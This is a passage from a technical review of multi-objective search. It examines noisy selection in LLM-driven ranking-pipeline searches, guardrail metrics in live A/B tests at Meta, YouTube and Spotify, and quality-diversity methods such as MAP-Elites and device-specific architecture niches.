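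Noise can also misdirect the search. In *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021) found that a method that treats the measured front as the true one concentrates its trials around results that scored well by luck. Their alternative averages over many plausible versions of the true front and produced a more even spread of trade-offs.

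### Searching whole pipelines

In the second campaign, the language model could also write the features and combine up to three models. Three runs of 50 steps, costing about ten dollars each, arrived at similar programs. They compare each hotel's price, stars and review score with those of the other hotels in the same search, count how often a hotel or destination occurs, and blend three different models. These are the scores on the held-out searches:

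| Program | Relevance (nDCG@10) | Bookings | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pipeline | 0.4222 | 0.4443 | 0.4105 |
| Tuned LambdaMART | 0.4296 | 0.4527 | 0.4231 |
| Run s0 | 0.4316 | 0.4545 | 0.4257 |
| Run s1 | 0.4322 | 0.4553 | 0.4215 |
| Run s2 | 0.4352 | 0.4582 | 0.4239 |

All three runs beat the starting pipeline on every objective, and they kept about 70% of their relevance gain outside the selection data. In the normal model above, that share means the spread of true scores is about one and a half times the spread of the noise.

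Patel and Patel say in their introduction that the evolved pipelines are "better on every objective at once, in all three runs". This is true relative to the starting pipeline, but run s1 has lower revenue than tuned LambdaMART, the stronger comparison (0.4215 versus 0.4231). Run s2 beats LambdaMART by 0.0057 on relevance and 0.0056 on bookings, both much larger than the noise, but its revenue lead is 0.0008, with a 95% interval from −0.0034 to 0.0047. Later in the paper, they claim only better relevance and bookings "at matching revenue", which fits the table better. The interval still allows a loss of 0.8% on the revenue score, though, and whether that counts as a match depends on how large a loss the company would accept.

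Run s0 has the highest revenue, 0.0026 above LambdaMART, but choosing it for that reason would repeat the mistake of selecting on a noisy score, this time on the held-out data. The interval for s2 implies a standard error of about 0.002, so the best of three equally good programs could look up to 0.0018 better than it is. On average, the three runs beat LambdaMART by 0.0006.

The experiment also doesn't show that the archive protected revenue. Bookings count toward all three objectives, so a search for relevance alone might have raised revenue just as much. Patel and Patel didn't run that search for comparison.

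The relevance result held when Patel and Patel trained on 280,000 searches, but only after they adjusted the pipeline from run s1. LambdaMART, retuned for the larger data, at first beat that pipeline on every objective. They then gave the pipeline's main model the same tuned settings, enlarged its second model to match and dropped the third. The adjusted pipeline scored 0.4619 on relevance, against 0.4544 for LambdaMART, and 0.4585 on revenue, against 0.4565. The revenue lead is again small enough to be noise.

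### Checking for room to improve

Before running the second campaign, Patel and Patel built one candidate by hand from published solutions to the 2013 competition. They required its gain to be at least 2.5 times the noise in the selection score. If even a well-informed person can't find an improvement clearly larger than the noise, a search in the same space will probably select candidates that scored well by chance. The hand-built candidate gained 0.013 nDCG@10 and passed.

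The reported gain would have failed the check if the noise figure had been the 0.007 reported for the first campaign, because the threshold would have been 2.5 times that, or 0.0175. The check must have used a noise figure of 0.0052 or less, perhaps from a larger set of scoring searches. A team that copies the rule therefore has to specify how noise is measured as well as the multiple. The reported gain covers only relevance. Revenue is noisier, and its final result was inconclusive, so a team that cares about revenue should run the check on it separately.

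Building the candidate also exposed errors that would have spoiled the search. One feature, each hotel's past booking rate, included the outcome the model was supposed to predict and lowered nDCG by 0.10. Leaving out each search's own outcome increased the drop to 0.13. For a hotel booked in two of ten searches, the rate then becomes one in nine for the searches that led to a booking and two in nine for the others, so a lower rate reveals a booking. Calculating the rate from a separate group of searches solved the problem.

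The other way to pass the check is to reduce the noise. In the first campaign, scoring programs on 6,000 searches instead of 1,600 halved the noise and tripled the gain that survived on held-out data. No other change affected that gain. In the normal model, halving the noise can at most double the real gain from one round of selection, so part of the tripling may come from chance or from gains building on one another. Even so, no final program in that campaign gained more than 0.0014. Noise falls with the square root of the number of searches, so halving it again would take about 24,000 searches.

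The evidence for the check is still limited. Patel and Patel derived it from one failed campaign and then used it to predict one success. They write that the two campaigns differ only in the search space, but the second also gave the language model feedback on each stage of the pipeline and told it which features had passed the check. Both campaigns used the same thirteen-year-old dataset, because newer public datasets lack bookings and revenue.

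No travel site has tested the programs on live customers, who might respond differently to a new order of hotels than the old records suggest. The archive also protects only the objectives it contains. Patel and Patel don't report how long the three-model pipelines take to answer a search or how they distribute exposure among hotels.

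## Guardrail metrics in large live ranking systems

Large websites can test a change on real customers, which nobody has yet done with EvoRank's hotel rankings. In an A/B test, a random share of users gets the new version, the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. When Microsoft's search engine, Bing, tested ads with extra links this way, revenue rose but users engaged less with the page, probably because the ads took up more space. After the team reduced the number of ads per search, engagement no longer suffered, and the change still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year.

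Engagement served here as a guardrail metric, a secondary metric that a change to a live system must not worsen beyond a set limit. This is constrained optimization, as in the fair rankings of an earlier section. A program can calculate the exposure in a ranking exactly, but a live test only estimates a guardrail metric, so whether a change passes can depend on how the company treats the margin of error.

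### Choosing a policy at Meta

*Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GEARS, a system at Meta that uses data from A/B tests with about half a billion users each. Each test compares several versions of a ranking. GEARS searches for policies that show different versions to different groups, such as one version to the most active quarter of users and another to everyone else. Because the tests assign versions at random, GEARS can estimate a policy's effect from how each version performed within each group, without running the policy.

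In the session that Yun and colleagues publish, the user asks GEARS to keep the gain on one metric while removing the loss on another. GEARS first generates hundreds of policies. It then draws many random sets of weights, scores every policy by the weighted sum of its metrics under each set, and keeps the best few for each set. Keeping only the best one would miss policies that lie in a dent in the Pareto front, like program D in the first section.

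GEARS then filters the hundreds of policies down to 29, allowing a tolerance for each metric, set as a multiple of the standard error. An ordinary Pareto filter would discard any policy that another beats, even by less than the margin of error. According to the paper's text, the GEARS filter keeps a policy unless another beats it on every metric by more than the tolerance. The pseudocode instead removes a policy if another is clearly better on one metric and no more than the tolerance worse on the rest.

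Suppose the tolerance is 0.03 points. Policy P changes the two metrics by +0.80% and 0.00%, and policy Q changes them by +0.95% and −0.02%. The rule in the text keeps both policies, but the pseudocode discards P, which is the one that doesn't harm the second metric. A filter meant to keep more candidates can therefore remove the safest ones before the guardrail check.

Sixteen of the 29 policies pass the guardrail check. The one GEARS recommends raises the first metric by 0.832% ± 0.039 and changes the second by −0.026% ± 0.034. That is 76% of the first-metric gain available without the guardrail, so the gain without it must have been about 1.09%.

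GEARS uses a language model to run the process, and the model writes the filters as code instead of judging the table of results directly. On 100 test requests, the quality of its first choice (nDCG@1) was 0.94 with code and 0.40 without.

### User groups that change

The recommended policy groups users by a count of their engagement over two days. The second metric's near-zero change is an average over these groups, so it could become a loss if users moved between groups after launch. GEARS therefore measures the share of users who change groups over six months. The share for this policy was 8%, below the 15% limit.

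That limit applies when users are split into two groups, with the top or bottom quarter in one and everyone else in the other. For four equal groups, the limit is 45%. If users' groups in six months were unrelated to their groups today, 37.5% of users would change groups in the two-way split and 75% in the four-way split. The four-way limit is considerably looser because it allows 60% of that random movement, compared with 40% for the two-way limit. Yun and colleagues rejected one product feature that moved about 20% of users across a two-way split and another that moved about 30%, which is not far from random.

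The check can't detect a change in how people respond if they stay in the same group. Yun and colleagues also followed one selected policy after filtering out unstable candidates, and its gains held for a month. That is encouraging, but they measure stability over six months.

### Two versions of one guardrail

The paper gives two versions of the guardrail test. In the description of the method, the lower end of the second metric's confidence interval must be at least zero. In the published session, the upper end (the value plus the interval) must be at least zero. The recommended policy's interval, −0.060% to +0.008%, fails the first test and passes the second.

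The first test requires evidence that the policy improves the guardrail metric, while the second requires only that the data be consistent with no harm. The table shows how often each test would pass a change, given the change's true effect and a 95% interval of ±0.034 points. The last column shows a compromise, which requires the lower end of the interval to be above −0.05%.

| True effect on the guardrail | Lower end at least 0 | Upper end at least 0 | Lower end above −0.05% |
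|---|---|---|---|
| +0.034% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 82% |
| −0.017% | 0.2% | 84% | 48% |
| −0.034% | under 0.1% | 50% | 15% |
| −0.050% | under 0.1% | 18% | 2.5% |

The strict test rejects nearly every harmless change, so it is of little use for a metric that people only want to hold steady. The lenient test has a worse fault, because it becomes easier to pass as the data get poorer. With a quarter of the users, the confidence interval is twice as wide, and a change with a true effect of −0.034% passes 84% of the time instead of 50%.

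In the GEARS paper, Yun and colleagues mark one version of a ranking as harmful because it changed a metric by −0.049% ± 0.043. They call three policies neutral on the same metric, with changes of −0.032%, −0.029% and −0.025%, each ± 0.057. The first result would also have counted as neutral if it had come with the wider interval.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule, a non-inferiority test of the kind in the last column. A team that wants people to play more music might add podcast listening as a guardrail, state how large a drop it would accept, and launch only if the data rule out a larger one. The GEARS policy would pass with an accepted drop of 0.06% or more. Under this rule, noisier data make the test harder to pass, but someone still has to choose the limit.

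Adding guardrails of this kind also increases the number of users an experiment needs, because under Spotify's rule a change must pass all of them. If each of five independent tests passes a harmless change 80% of the time, the change passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires each test to pass the change 96% of the time, which takes about 1.8 times as many users. InfoQ (2021) reports that Airbnb has separate guardrails for statistical power, the size of a loss and the significance of a loss.

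At Meta, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, propose replacing the lenient test with an estimate of the expected loss. If the measured change is *m* and its standard error is *s*, the expected loss is

$$s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)-m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a point under it. The formula averages over the possible true effects, counts any gain as zero, and starts with no assumption about which effects are likely. For the GEARS policy, it gives an expected loss of about 0.027% and a 93% chance that the true effect is negative. The paper by Yun and colleagues describes the same result as "fully eliminating the guardrail violation".

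Alcain and colleagues chose to block changes with an expected loss above 1%, a rule that reproduced all 17 decisions of an expert committee. Blocking changes with more than an 80% chance of harm also reproduced all 17. The GEARS policy would easily pass the first rule but fail the second. The 17 experiments were roughly 60 times as noisy as the GEARS test, so the 1% limit that made sense for them would be far too generous for GEARS. A company has to set the limit for each metric separately.

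### How small losses add up

A loss of 0.026% may be acceptable in exchange for a gain of 0.832%. But if 100 launched changes each lower a metric by 0.026%, the metric falls by 2.6%, even though each change may have passed as neutral. Yun and colleagues base their cost estimates on 400 experiments a year. The gains they report for GEARS on the first metric range from 0.011% to 0.14% across seven products, so a loss of 0.026% is not negligible by comparison.

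The total depends on whether the changes are harmful on average. Suppose their true effects on the guardrail have a standard deviation of 0.02 points and the tests are as precise as in the GEARS session. If the effects average zero, the lenient test removes some of the worst changes, and 100 changes that pass will together raise the metric by about 0.3%. If the effects average −0.02%, 100 changes that pass will lower it by about 1.25%, compared with 2% without a guardrail, so the test prevents little more than a third of the loss.

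A search for the highest score on a conflicting metric is likely to be in the second situation. Among the policies that pass, those with the largest gains tend to use up the tolerance, much as programs use up a ten-second time limit. All four results that Yun and colleagues call neutral are slightly negative, but three of them come from one experiment, so those three provide little more evidence than a single result.

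Adding up the results of several changes quickly reveals such losses. Two independent changes of −0.026% ± 0.034 each sum to −0.052% ± 0.048, an interval that no longer includes zero. The sum probably still understates the harm because some changes passed only by luck, an effect that Alcain and colleagues call the "Safe" Winner's Curse.

Adding up separate effects is also accurate only if they don't interact. *What Matters in a Measure* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with 26 combinations of improvements to a search engine. In most of them the gains did not add up, and some combinations made results worse. A company can avoid this problem with a holdout group, a set of users who get no new features for months and are then compared with everyone else. The paper reports holdouts of six months at Facebook and a year at Pinterest.

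Teams can also keep very small losses from accumulating by measuring them before launch. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a testing platform at Meta that looks for slowdowns and other losses of computing efficiency as small as 0.01%. This is possible because the platform compares programs running on machines, which avoids the variation in how people behave.

A company can also judge its launch rule by the total effect of the changes it would have approved. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) does this for 123 tests at Netflix and finds that a new rule would have raised cumulative returns by over 33%. The calculation measures gains Netflix wanted, but the same method would work for a guardrail metric.

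### Weights that adjust themselves

GEARS discards a policy that breaks a guardrail. At YouTube, a system called ACT changes the ranking until it meets the guardrail again. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, state the problem as

$$\min_W \lVert W\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad S_i(W)\ge\epsilon_i \text{ for every } i.$$

*W* is a list of weights in the ranking formula, one for each secondary metric. $S_i(W)$ is the level of metric *i* under those weights, and $\epsilon_i$ is the minimum level required. Setting every weight to zero leaves the ranking unchanged, so the smallest weights that meet every minimum change it least.

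A weight that works today may fail next month if engineers retrain the main model. Suppose video A has a main score of 2.0 and a 10% chance of a like, while video B has a main score of 1.7 and a 50% chance. If the formula adds *w* times the chance of a like to the main score, then at *w* = 1 the totals are 2.1 and 2.2, and B ranks first. If retraining doubles the main scores to 4.0 and 3.4, their ratio and the like term stay the same, but the totals become 4.1 and 3.9, so A ranks first and likes fall. Keeping B first now takes a weight above 1.5. Changes in viewers' habits or in the available videos can also push a metric below its minimum.

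To find new weights, ACT has to estimate how users would respond to rankings they have never seen. For a small share of requests, YouTube picks two candidate videos at random, shows them in prominent positions and records the response. ACT can then score both videos in each pair with any trial weights and average the metric over the higher-scoring video from each pair. For likes, the estimate is the share of these higher-scoring videos that users liked. Random pairs matter because ordinary records mostly cover videos that the old ranking favored.

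ACT tries a grid of weights and keeps the smallest combination whose estimates meet the minimums. The grid grows exponentially with the number of metrics, so ACT handles them in small groups while holding the other weights fixed. In production, YouTube sets one weight at a time. This could go wrong if changing one weight moved another metric, but when Chang and colleagues reversed the order in which they set the weights for two metrics, the first metric's weight stayed the same.

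The process repeats regularly, such as daily, and sets separate weights for the current system and each experiment. If all versions meet the same minimums, a gain on the main metric is less likely to come from worsening a secondary one.

Chang and colleagues ran a live test with a model they had altered to lower a secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT (interval −2.32% to −2.18%). ACT therefore removed 83% of the drop but did not fully protect this guardrail metric, and the remaining loss is nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves it. On a second metric, ACT reduced a change of +0.39% to +0.03%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

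The method may account for part of the shortfall. Across 100 past tests, the estimates from random pairs correlated at 0.82 with the live changes in the first metric, so they explain about two thirds of the variation. ACT treats the estimate as exact and chooses the smallest weight that meets the minimum. Even if the estimates were right on average, a weight that only just qualifies would fall short about half the time. Requiring the estimate to clear the minimum by a margin would help, but it would worsen the main metric somewhat.

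### Slow pages in live tests

Live tests partly protect latency even when it is not a guardrail, because delays change what users do. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports experiments in which Google deliberately slowed its results pages for some users.

| Added delay | Point at which Google paused | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | before sending anything | 4 weeks | no figure given |
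| 100 ms | before sending anything | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 ms | after sending the page header | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 400 ms | after sending the page header | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| 200 ms | after sending the ads | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

For two weeks, Bing slowed its pages by 100 ms for a tenth of its users and by 250 ms for another tenth. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) calculates from the results that each 100 ms saved raises revenue by 0.6%.

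RankEvolve's best program added 592 ms to a query, a delay that its offline score did not measure. At the rate found in Bing's tests, that delay would reduce revenue by about 3.5%, and at the rate found in Google's, it would reduce searches by about 0.9%. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate beyond the delays tested and because RankEvolve's timings come from research code. A live test of the program would have measured the net effect of its better results and longer delay.

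A slowdown experiment also helps separate a feature's value from the revenue lost to a slow first version. If a feature raises revenue by 1% and adds 50 ms of latency, the delay probably costs about 0.3% of revenue, so an efficient version might raise revenue by 1.3%.

This protection covers only delays that users notice. Bing found no effect on key metrics when it delayed part of the right-hand column by 250 ms in a test with almost 20 million users. A system could therefore use much more computing power, or delay the less visible parts of a page, without lowering its headline score.

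Short tests also underestimate the harm. For users Google followed from the start, the 400 ms delay reduced searches by 0.44% in the first three weeks and by 0.74% in the next three. They still made an average of 0.21% fewer searches over the five weeks after the delay ended.

Small delays add up, as small losses on other metrics do. At Bing's rate, a 10 ms delay costs 0.06% of revenue, which an ordinary test could easily miss, and ten such delays cost 0.6%. In 2017, each tenth of a second saved was worth $18 million a year to Bing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) therefore recommends making latency a guardrail metric.

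Live measurements can also be wrong. Kohavi and colleagues describe a script that slowed Bing's results page. It changed the timing so that browsers reported more of the clicks people were already making, which made it look as if people were clicking more.

### Fast offline scores and slow live ones

Live tests take days or weeks and can annoy users, so an automated search can't run one for every candidate. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents at YouTube. The offline agent runs every five minutes, proposes changes to a recommendation model and scores them on recorded data. The online agent runs once a day, chooses which candidates to test on users, and stops tests that look unpromising. Together they run on the order of 100 experiments a week, whereas engineers ran roughly one to ten. People review the live results at the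 end.

The online agent's prompt includes guardrails, such as a 1% limit on how much a certain metric may rise. The offline agent's prompt has none, although the agent can see earlier live results and is supposed to avoid changes that did badly. An offline search can therefore spend much of its time improving candidates that a live guardrail will later reject. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports candidates that qualified on the offline score and then failed on protected metrics.

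A 1% limit on each change is also loose at this pace, because ten launches that each reach it would move the metric by about 10%.

Among the improvements that Wang and colleagues report, one raised a metric for its own part of YouTube by 0.12% and changed the metric for YouTube as a whole by −0.02% (interval −0.05% to +0.01%). The site-wide drop could be chance, or the change may have drawn some activity from other parts of the site. Another change cut training time to a quarter, with a site-wide effect of −0.01% (interval −0.05% to +0.03%). Its expected loss is about 0.014% by the formula of Alcain and colleagues, and the team could weigh that loss against the computing saved.

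Repeated live feedback can also lead a search to changes that improve both the target metric and the guardrail metrics. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an agent tried five successive strategies on an online shopping system. The first raised sales by 1.1% but lowered the guardrail metrics by 0.4% on average. The fifth raised sales by 4.8% and the guardrail metrics by 0.3%. A rule that stopped the search at the first guardrail violation would have ended it before the fifth strategy.

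*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that blocks a change that does severe damage, refers a moderate loss to a person, and only records movements in less important metrics. Human review makes sense for a loss that might be worth accepting, but only a large enough loss triggers it. A reviewer who sees one experiment at a time will still miss a metric that falls by 0.026% with each launch.

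## Architectures kept for every size of device

A guardrail metric sets one limit, but a company that puts an image classifier on many kinds of device has a different limit for each. A new phone can run a much larger network than a doorbell camera. The company could run a separate constrained search for every device. *Tackling Neural Architecture Search With Quality Diversity Optimization* (Schneider, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a single search that keeps the most accurate network it finds for each device. This is a form of quality-diversity search, in which candidates compete only with others that have similar properties.

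### Filling a grid

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score and a few properties, then divides the range of each property into intervals to form a grid of cells. The algorithm makes some random candidates, measures them and puts each one in the cell that matches its properties. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the candidate there and measures the copy. If the cell that matches the copy's properties is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, the copy takes that cell; otherwise, the algorithm discards the copy. It repeats this process of picking, copying and measuring until the budget runs out.

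Suppose the candidates are retrieval programs, the score is recall, and the grid has four cells: latency below or above 100 ms, and memory below or above 1 GB. A search might begin like this:

| Program | Origin | Latency | Memory | Recall | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | random | 80 ms | 0.5 GB | 0.78 | fills the fast, small cell |
| Q | random | 150 ms | 0.8 GB | 0.81 | fills the slow, small cell |
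| R | changed copy of Q | 180 ms | 2.0 GB | 0.86 | fills the slow, large cell |
| S | changed copy of R | 160 ms | 1.5 GB | 0.84 | loses to R |
| T | changed copy of R | 90 ms | 0.9 GB | 0.82 | replaces P |

A loop that kept only the best program would have rejected T, because R has higher recall. The grid compares T with P instead, and keeps T. T ended up in a fast cell even though it came from a slow program. Mouret and Clune argue that such moves between cells are a reason to search all the cells together, and cite an experiment in which a joint search found better candidates than a separate search for each cell.

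The cell for fast programs that use a lot of memory is still empty. It may stay empty because no such program exists or because the search never finds one.

### One network per device

Q keeps its cell in this example, although T would be better for anyone who can wait 150 ms and spare 0.9 GB. Schneider and colleagues avoid this by letting cells overlap. Each cell, which they call a niche, represents a device, and a network belongs to every niche whose limits it meets. A network that takes 8 ms belongs to both the niche for devices that allow 10 ms and the niche for those that allow 20 ms.

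Let $f_1(A)$ be the error of network *A* on the selection data, and let $f_2(A),\dots,f_k(A)$ be properties such as latency and size. Niche *j* contains the networks whose properties all lie within its limits, and the search looks for the most accurate network in each niche:

$$N_j=\{A : l_{ij}\le f_i(A)<u_{ij}\ \text{for } i=2,\dots,k\},\qquad A_j^*=\arg\min_{A\in N_j} f_1(A).$$

If niches have only upper limits, and those limits rise with device size, each niche contains the one before it, so the lowest possible error cannot rise as devices get larger. Each niche is an ordinary constrained optimization problem, but one trained network can improve the solutions to several of them.

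Training a network is expensive, so the search chooses what to train with more care than MAP-Elites does. From the results so far, *D*, it builds statistical models that predict a new network's error and its properties. It then trains the network with the highest expected joint improvement,

$$\alpha(A)=\sum_{j=1}^{c}P(A\in N_j\mid D)\;\mathrm{E}\big[\max(e_j-y,\;0)\big],$$

where *c* is the number of niches, $e_j$ is the lowest error found so far in niche *j*, and *y* is the uncertain error of the new network. For each device, the rule multiplies the probability that the network fits by the expected reduction in that device's error, and then it adds up the results. FairBO uses the same product for its single fairness limit. The sum over niches comes from an algorithm called BOP-Elites, the subject of *Bayesian Optimisation for Quality Diversity Search with Coupled Descriptor Functions* (Kent,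 Gaier and colleagues, 2024).

For example, suppose three devices allow 5, 10 and 20 ms, and the best networks so far have errors of 12%, 10% and 9%. Network X should have an error of 8.5%. It certainly fits the 20 ms limit and has a 10% chance of fitting the 10 ms limit, so its expected joint improvement is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.65 percentage points. Network Y should have an error of 9.5%. It certainly fits the 10 and 20 ms limits and has a 60% chance of fitting the 5 ms limit, so its expected joint improvement is 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.0 percentage points. The search trains Y, although X would probably have been the most accurate network yet. The rule gives every device the same weight, no matter how many customers own it.

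### When only a few limits matter

A multi-objective search tries to find the whole Pareto front of error and latency, which can waste training runs. If the only two devices have latency limits of 10 and 20 ms, a network that takes 14 ms may be on the front but useless, because it is too slow for the first device and the second may already have a slower, more accurate one. If many limits are close together, almost every part of the front serves some device, so a search aimed at niches should have less of an advantage.

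Schneider and colleagues tested this on NAS-Bench-201, the collection of small networks described earlier, and on NAS-Bench-101, a larger collection of the same kind. They set limits on latency in the first and on the number of parameters in the second. They used four combinations of collection and image set, each with two, five or ten niches, for a total of 12 test problems. Each search could use as much training as 200 networks need, and they ran every search 100 times. They scored each search by adding up the lowest error in each niche, counting an empty niche as 100% error.

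They compared three niche searches with multi-objective versions built in the same way. ParEGO\*, for example, combines error and latency using new random weights at every step, so it covers the front over time. The methods whose names end in HB train many networks briefly and continue with the best third. The table gives each method's average rank on test data among seven methods, including random search. The last three columns show the time the multi-objective search took to reach a given result as a multiple of the niche search's time, averaged over four problems each.

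| Niche search | Multi-objective search | Ranks | 2 niches | 5 niches | 10 niches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOP-ElitesHB | ParEGOHB | 1.42 and 4.33 | 4.34 | 1.34 | 1.55 |
| BOP-Elites\* | ParEGO\* | 2.08 and 3.25 | 1.66 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| qdHB | moHB\* | 5.00 and 6.50 | 1.53 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The niche searches rank higher in every pair, and their speed advantage is largest with two niches, as expected. Schneider and colleagues conclude that all their methods are more efficient than the multi-objective ones. This is true of the averages over all 12 problems, but the multi-objective search was faster in 9 of the 36 separate comparisons, all with five or ten niches.

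Targeting niches also mattered less than having a good predictive model. In the researchers' analysis, using a model lowered the final summed error by about 11 points, while targeting niches lowered it by about 7. qdHB, which has no model, did little better than random search, which had an average rank of 5.42.

In the problems with five or ten niches, some searches found no network for the smallest devices, and the niche searches sometimes missed these devices more often than competing searches did. Only 1% of networks fit the smallest niche, so a random sample of ten contains one about a tenth of the time. The random forests that predicted latency and size can't predict a value lower than any in their training data, so they do little to direct the search toward smaller networks. In one test, replacing the forests with a group of neural networks reduced the number of runs that missed the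 smallest niche from five in 30 to one in 30.

Multi-objective search is also safer for a company that doesn't yet know its devices' limits. Schneider and colleagues compared the fronts that the methods found, ignoring the niches. ParEGO\* clearly outperformed BOP-Elites\* on the two-niche problems and performed similarly on the others. If a company searched for networks for 10 and 20 ms limits and later released a device with a 14 ms limit, the device could run the 10 ms network, but the search would not have been optimized for networks that use the other 4 ms.

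Another experiment compared a joint search with separate searches for seven latency limits on a Samsung phone, from 15 to 33 ms. The joint search used MAP-Elites and tried about 50,000 networks, roughly as many as the seven evolutionary searches combined. It did about as well as they did, with an error 0.06 to 0.16 points lower at six of the limits and 0.03 points higher at the strictest. These errors came from a program that predicts accuracy, and differences this small might disappear if someone trained the networks.

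### What a cell protects

A grid protects a property only if the property is one of its axes and the final choice comes from a cell with an acceptable value for that property. RankEvolve's grid, for example, had no latency axis. Within each cell, the search still selects by the headline score. The device niches protect latency or size, but in each niche the search keeps the network with the highest clean accuracy, and that network may be as easy to attack as the searched networks in the earlier section.

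Even the best network in a cell may be poor. The search shows how much accuracy is lost at each limit, and the company has to decide whether to accept that loss. In one test, Schneider and colleagues compressed a network that recognizes dog breeds, which had an error of 20%. The best versions with 69%, 55% and 48% of the original parameters had errors of 28%, 29% and 31%.

A grid quickly becomes too large to fill as it gains axes. With ten steps per axis, two axes give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, divide the space into a fixed number of regions instead. But a thousand regions in six dimensions allow only about three steps along each axis, so a fast program and a fairly slow one could end up in the same region. Device niches avoid this growth because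 a company needs one niche per device, not one for every combination of properties. The architecture searches with limits on both latency and size still used at most ten niches.

A fine grid is useful when people want to see what is possible before setting any limits. *A Collection of Quality Diversity Optimization Problems Derived from Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds of grid for this. The interpretability grids arrange models by how many input features they use and how strongly those features interact, since a model with few features and weak interactions is easier to interpret. These grids have between 600 and 2,200 cells. The resource grids arrange models by size on disk and prediction time, and have 1,089 cells each.

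For random forests on four datasets, MAP-Elites filled 35% to 81% of the interpretability cells in 100,000 tries, while random search filled 10% to 29%. The two methods' highest accuracies differed by at most 0.0003. A team that compared only those accuracies would have missed that MAP-Elites found two to six times as many kinds of model.

Both 2022 studies assumed measurements without noise, but noise can put a candidate in the wrong cell. Suppose a cell is for programs that run in under 50 ms, a program actually takes 52 ms, and the timing error has a standard deviation of 3 ms. A single measurement will put the program below 50 ms about a quarter of the time. If slower programs tend to score higher, it may then outscore the programs that belong in the cell and take their place, even though it exceeds the limit. Averaging nine measurements reduces the chance of this mistake to about 2%.

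Measuring every candidate nine times would take a lot of time. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, use a quarter of all measurements to recheck candidates already in the grid, mostly the leading ones in their cells. Their method takes a candidate out, measures it again, combines the new result with the old ones and places the candidate according to the combined estimate. Each cell stores up to eight candidates, so a runner-up can take over if the leader moves. On standard test problems, this method matched or beat the best earlier method for each.

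### Diverse programs from language models

The architecture searches used axes that people cared about directly. Recent program searches often measure diversity by how different the code is, which may not improve speed or any other secondary objective.

*QDEvo* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write programs for problems such as planning delivery routes, and scores each program on solution quality and running time. It embeds each program's code and groups programs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Within each group, it keeps the Pareto front of quality and running time. As in EvoRank's archive, a slow program can't replace a faster one, and a program that takes an unusual approach competes only with similar ones.

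On six tasks that traded quality against running time, QDEvo had a larger hypervolume than three rival methods, but its lead over the best rival was always below 1%. Two other versions of QDEvo did not use these groups. One used a grid based on the structure of the code, and the other ignored the code and only kept its programs spread out along the Pareto front. On a routing task with 200 customers, hypervolume was 1.194 with the groups, 1.190 with the grid and 1.189 with the front-only version. Over four tasks, the grid beat the front-only version once, tied once and lost twice. On one task, the front-only version was closer on average to the best known front than the version with groups, at a distance of 0.310 against 0.366.

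Diversity in the code may therefore have improved the trade-off slightly, but there is no evidence that it protected speed. Every version's score included running time, and neither measure isolates running time.

*Loreley* (Chen, 2026) compares quality-diversity search with simpler methods more directly. Coding agents tried to make Zstandard, a widely used compression library, compress data faster. The sequential search always edited the best version so far, much like autoresearch. The independent search started from the original code every time. The quality-diversity search chose a version to edit from a grid of stored versions, arranged by embeddings of their code. Each method had seven runs of 48 attempts. The table shows changes in speed on held-out data for the version each run selected.

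| Search | Compression, mean | Decompression, mean | Decompression, median | Runs with slower decompression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +0.50% | −0.26% | −0.08% | 6 of 7 |
| Quality-diversity | +0.82% | +0.15% | +0.22% | 3 of 7 |
| Sequential | +0.96% | +1.12% | −0.06% | 4 of 7 |

On compression, the headline score, quality-diversity search scored 0.14% behind sequential search, with an interval from −0.56% to +0.16%, so neither method is clearly better. Keeping several versions did affect the course of the search. Four of the seven quality-diversity winners descended from a version that was not the best when the search stored it, and that a sequential search would have discarded. Chen found no resulting advantage after 48 attempts.

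Decompression speed affected the final choice only through a requirement that the winner be at most 0.5% slower than the original on the selection data. Quality-diversity search did 0.41% better on decompression speed than independent search, with an interval from 0.08% to 0.70%. The evidence is weak because Chen made this comparison after the main analysis and another test gives a p-value of 0.078. Sequential search has a higher mean only because one run made decompression 7.9% faster. On held-out data, three of the 21 winners broke the 0.5% limit, two from independent search and one from sequential search.

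The better decompression results may be due entirely to how each search compared versions, rather than to diversity. Within each cell, the quality-diversity search kept a Pareto front with decompression speed as one of three objectives, whereas the sequential search compared versions on compression alone. The cells had no connection to speed, and they were unstable because Loreley recalculated the grid's axes as new versions arrived. In an earlier Zstandard search, 43% of the versions that entered the grid would have been in a different cell by the end.

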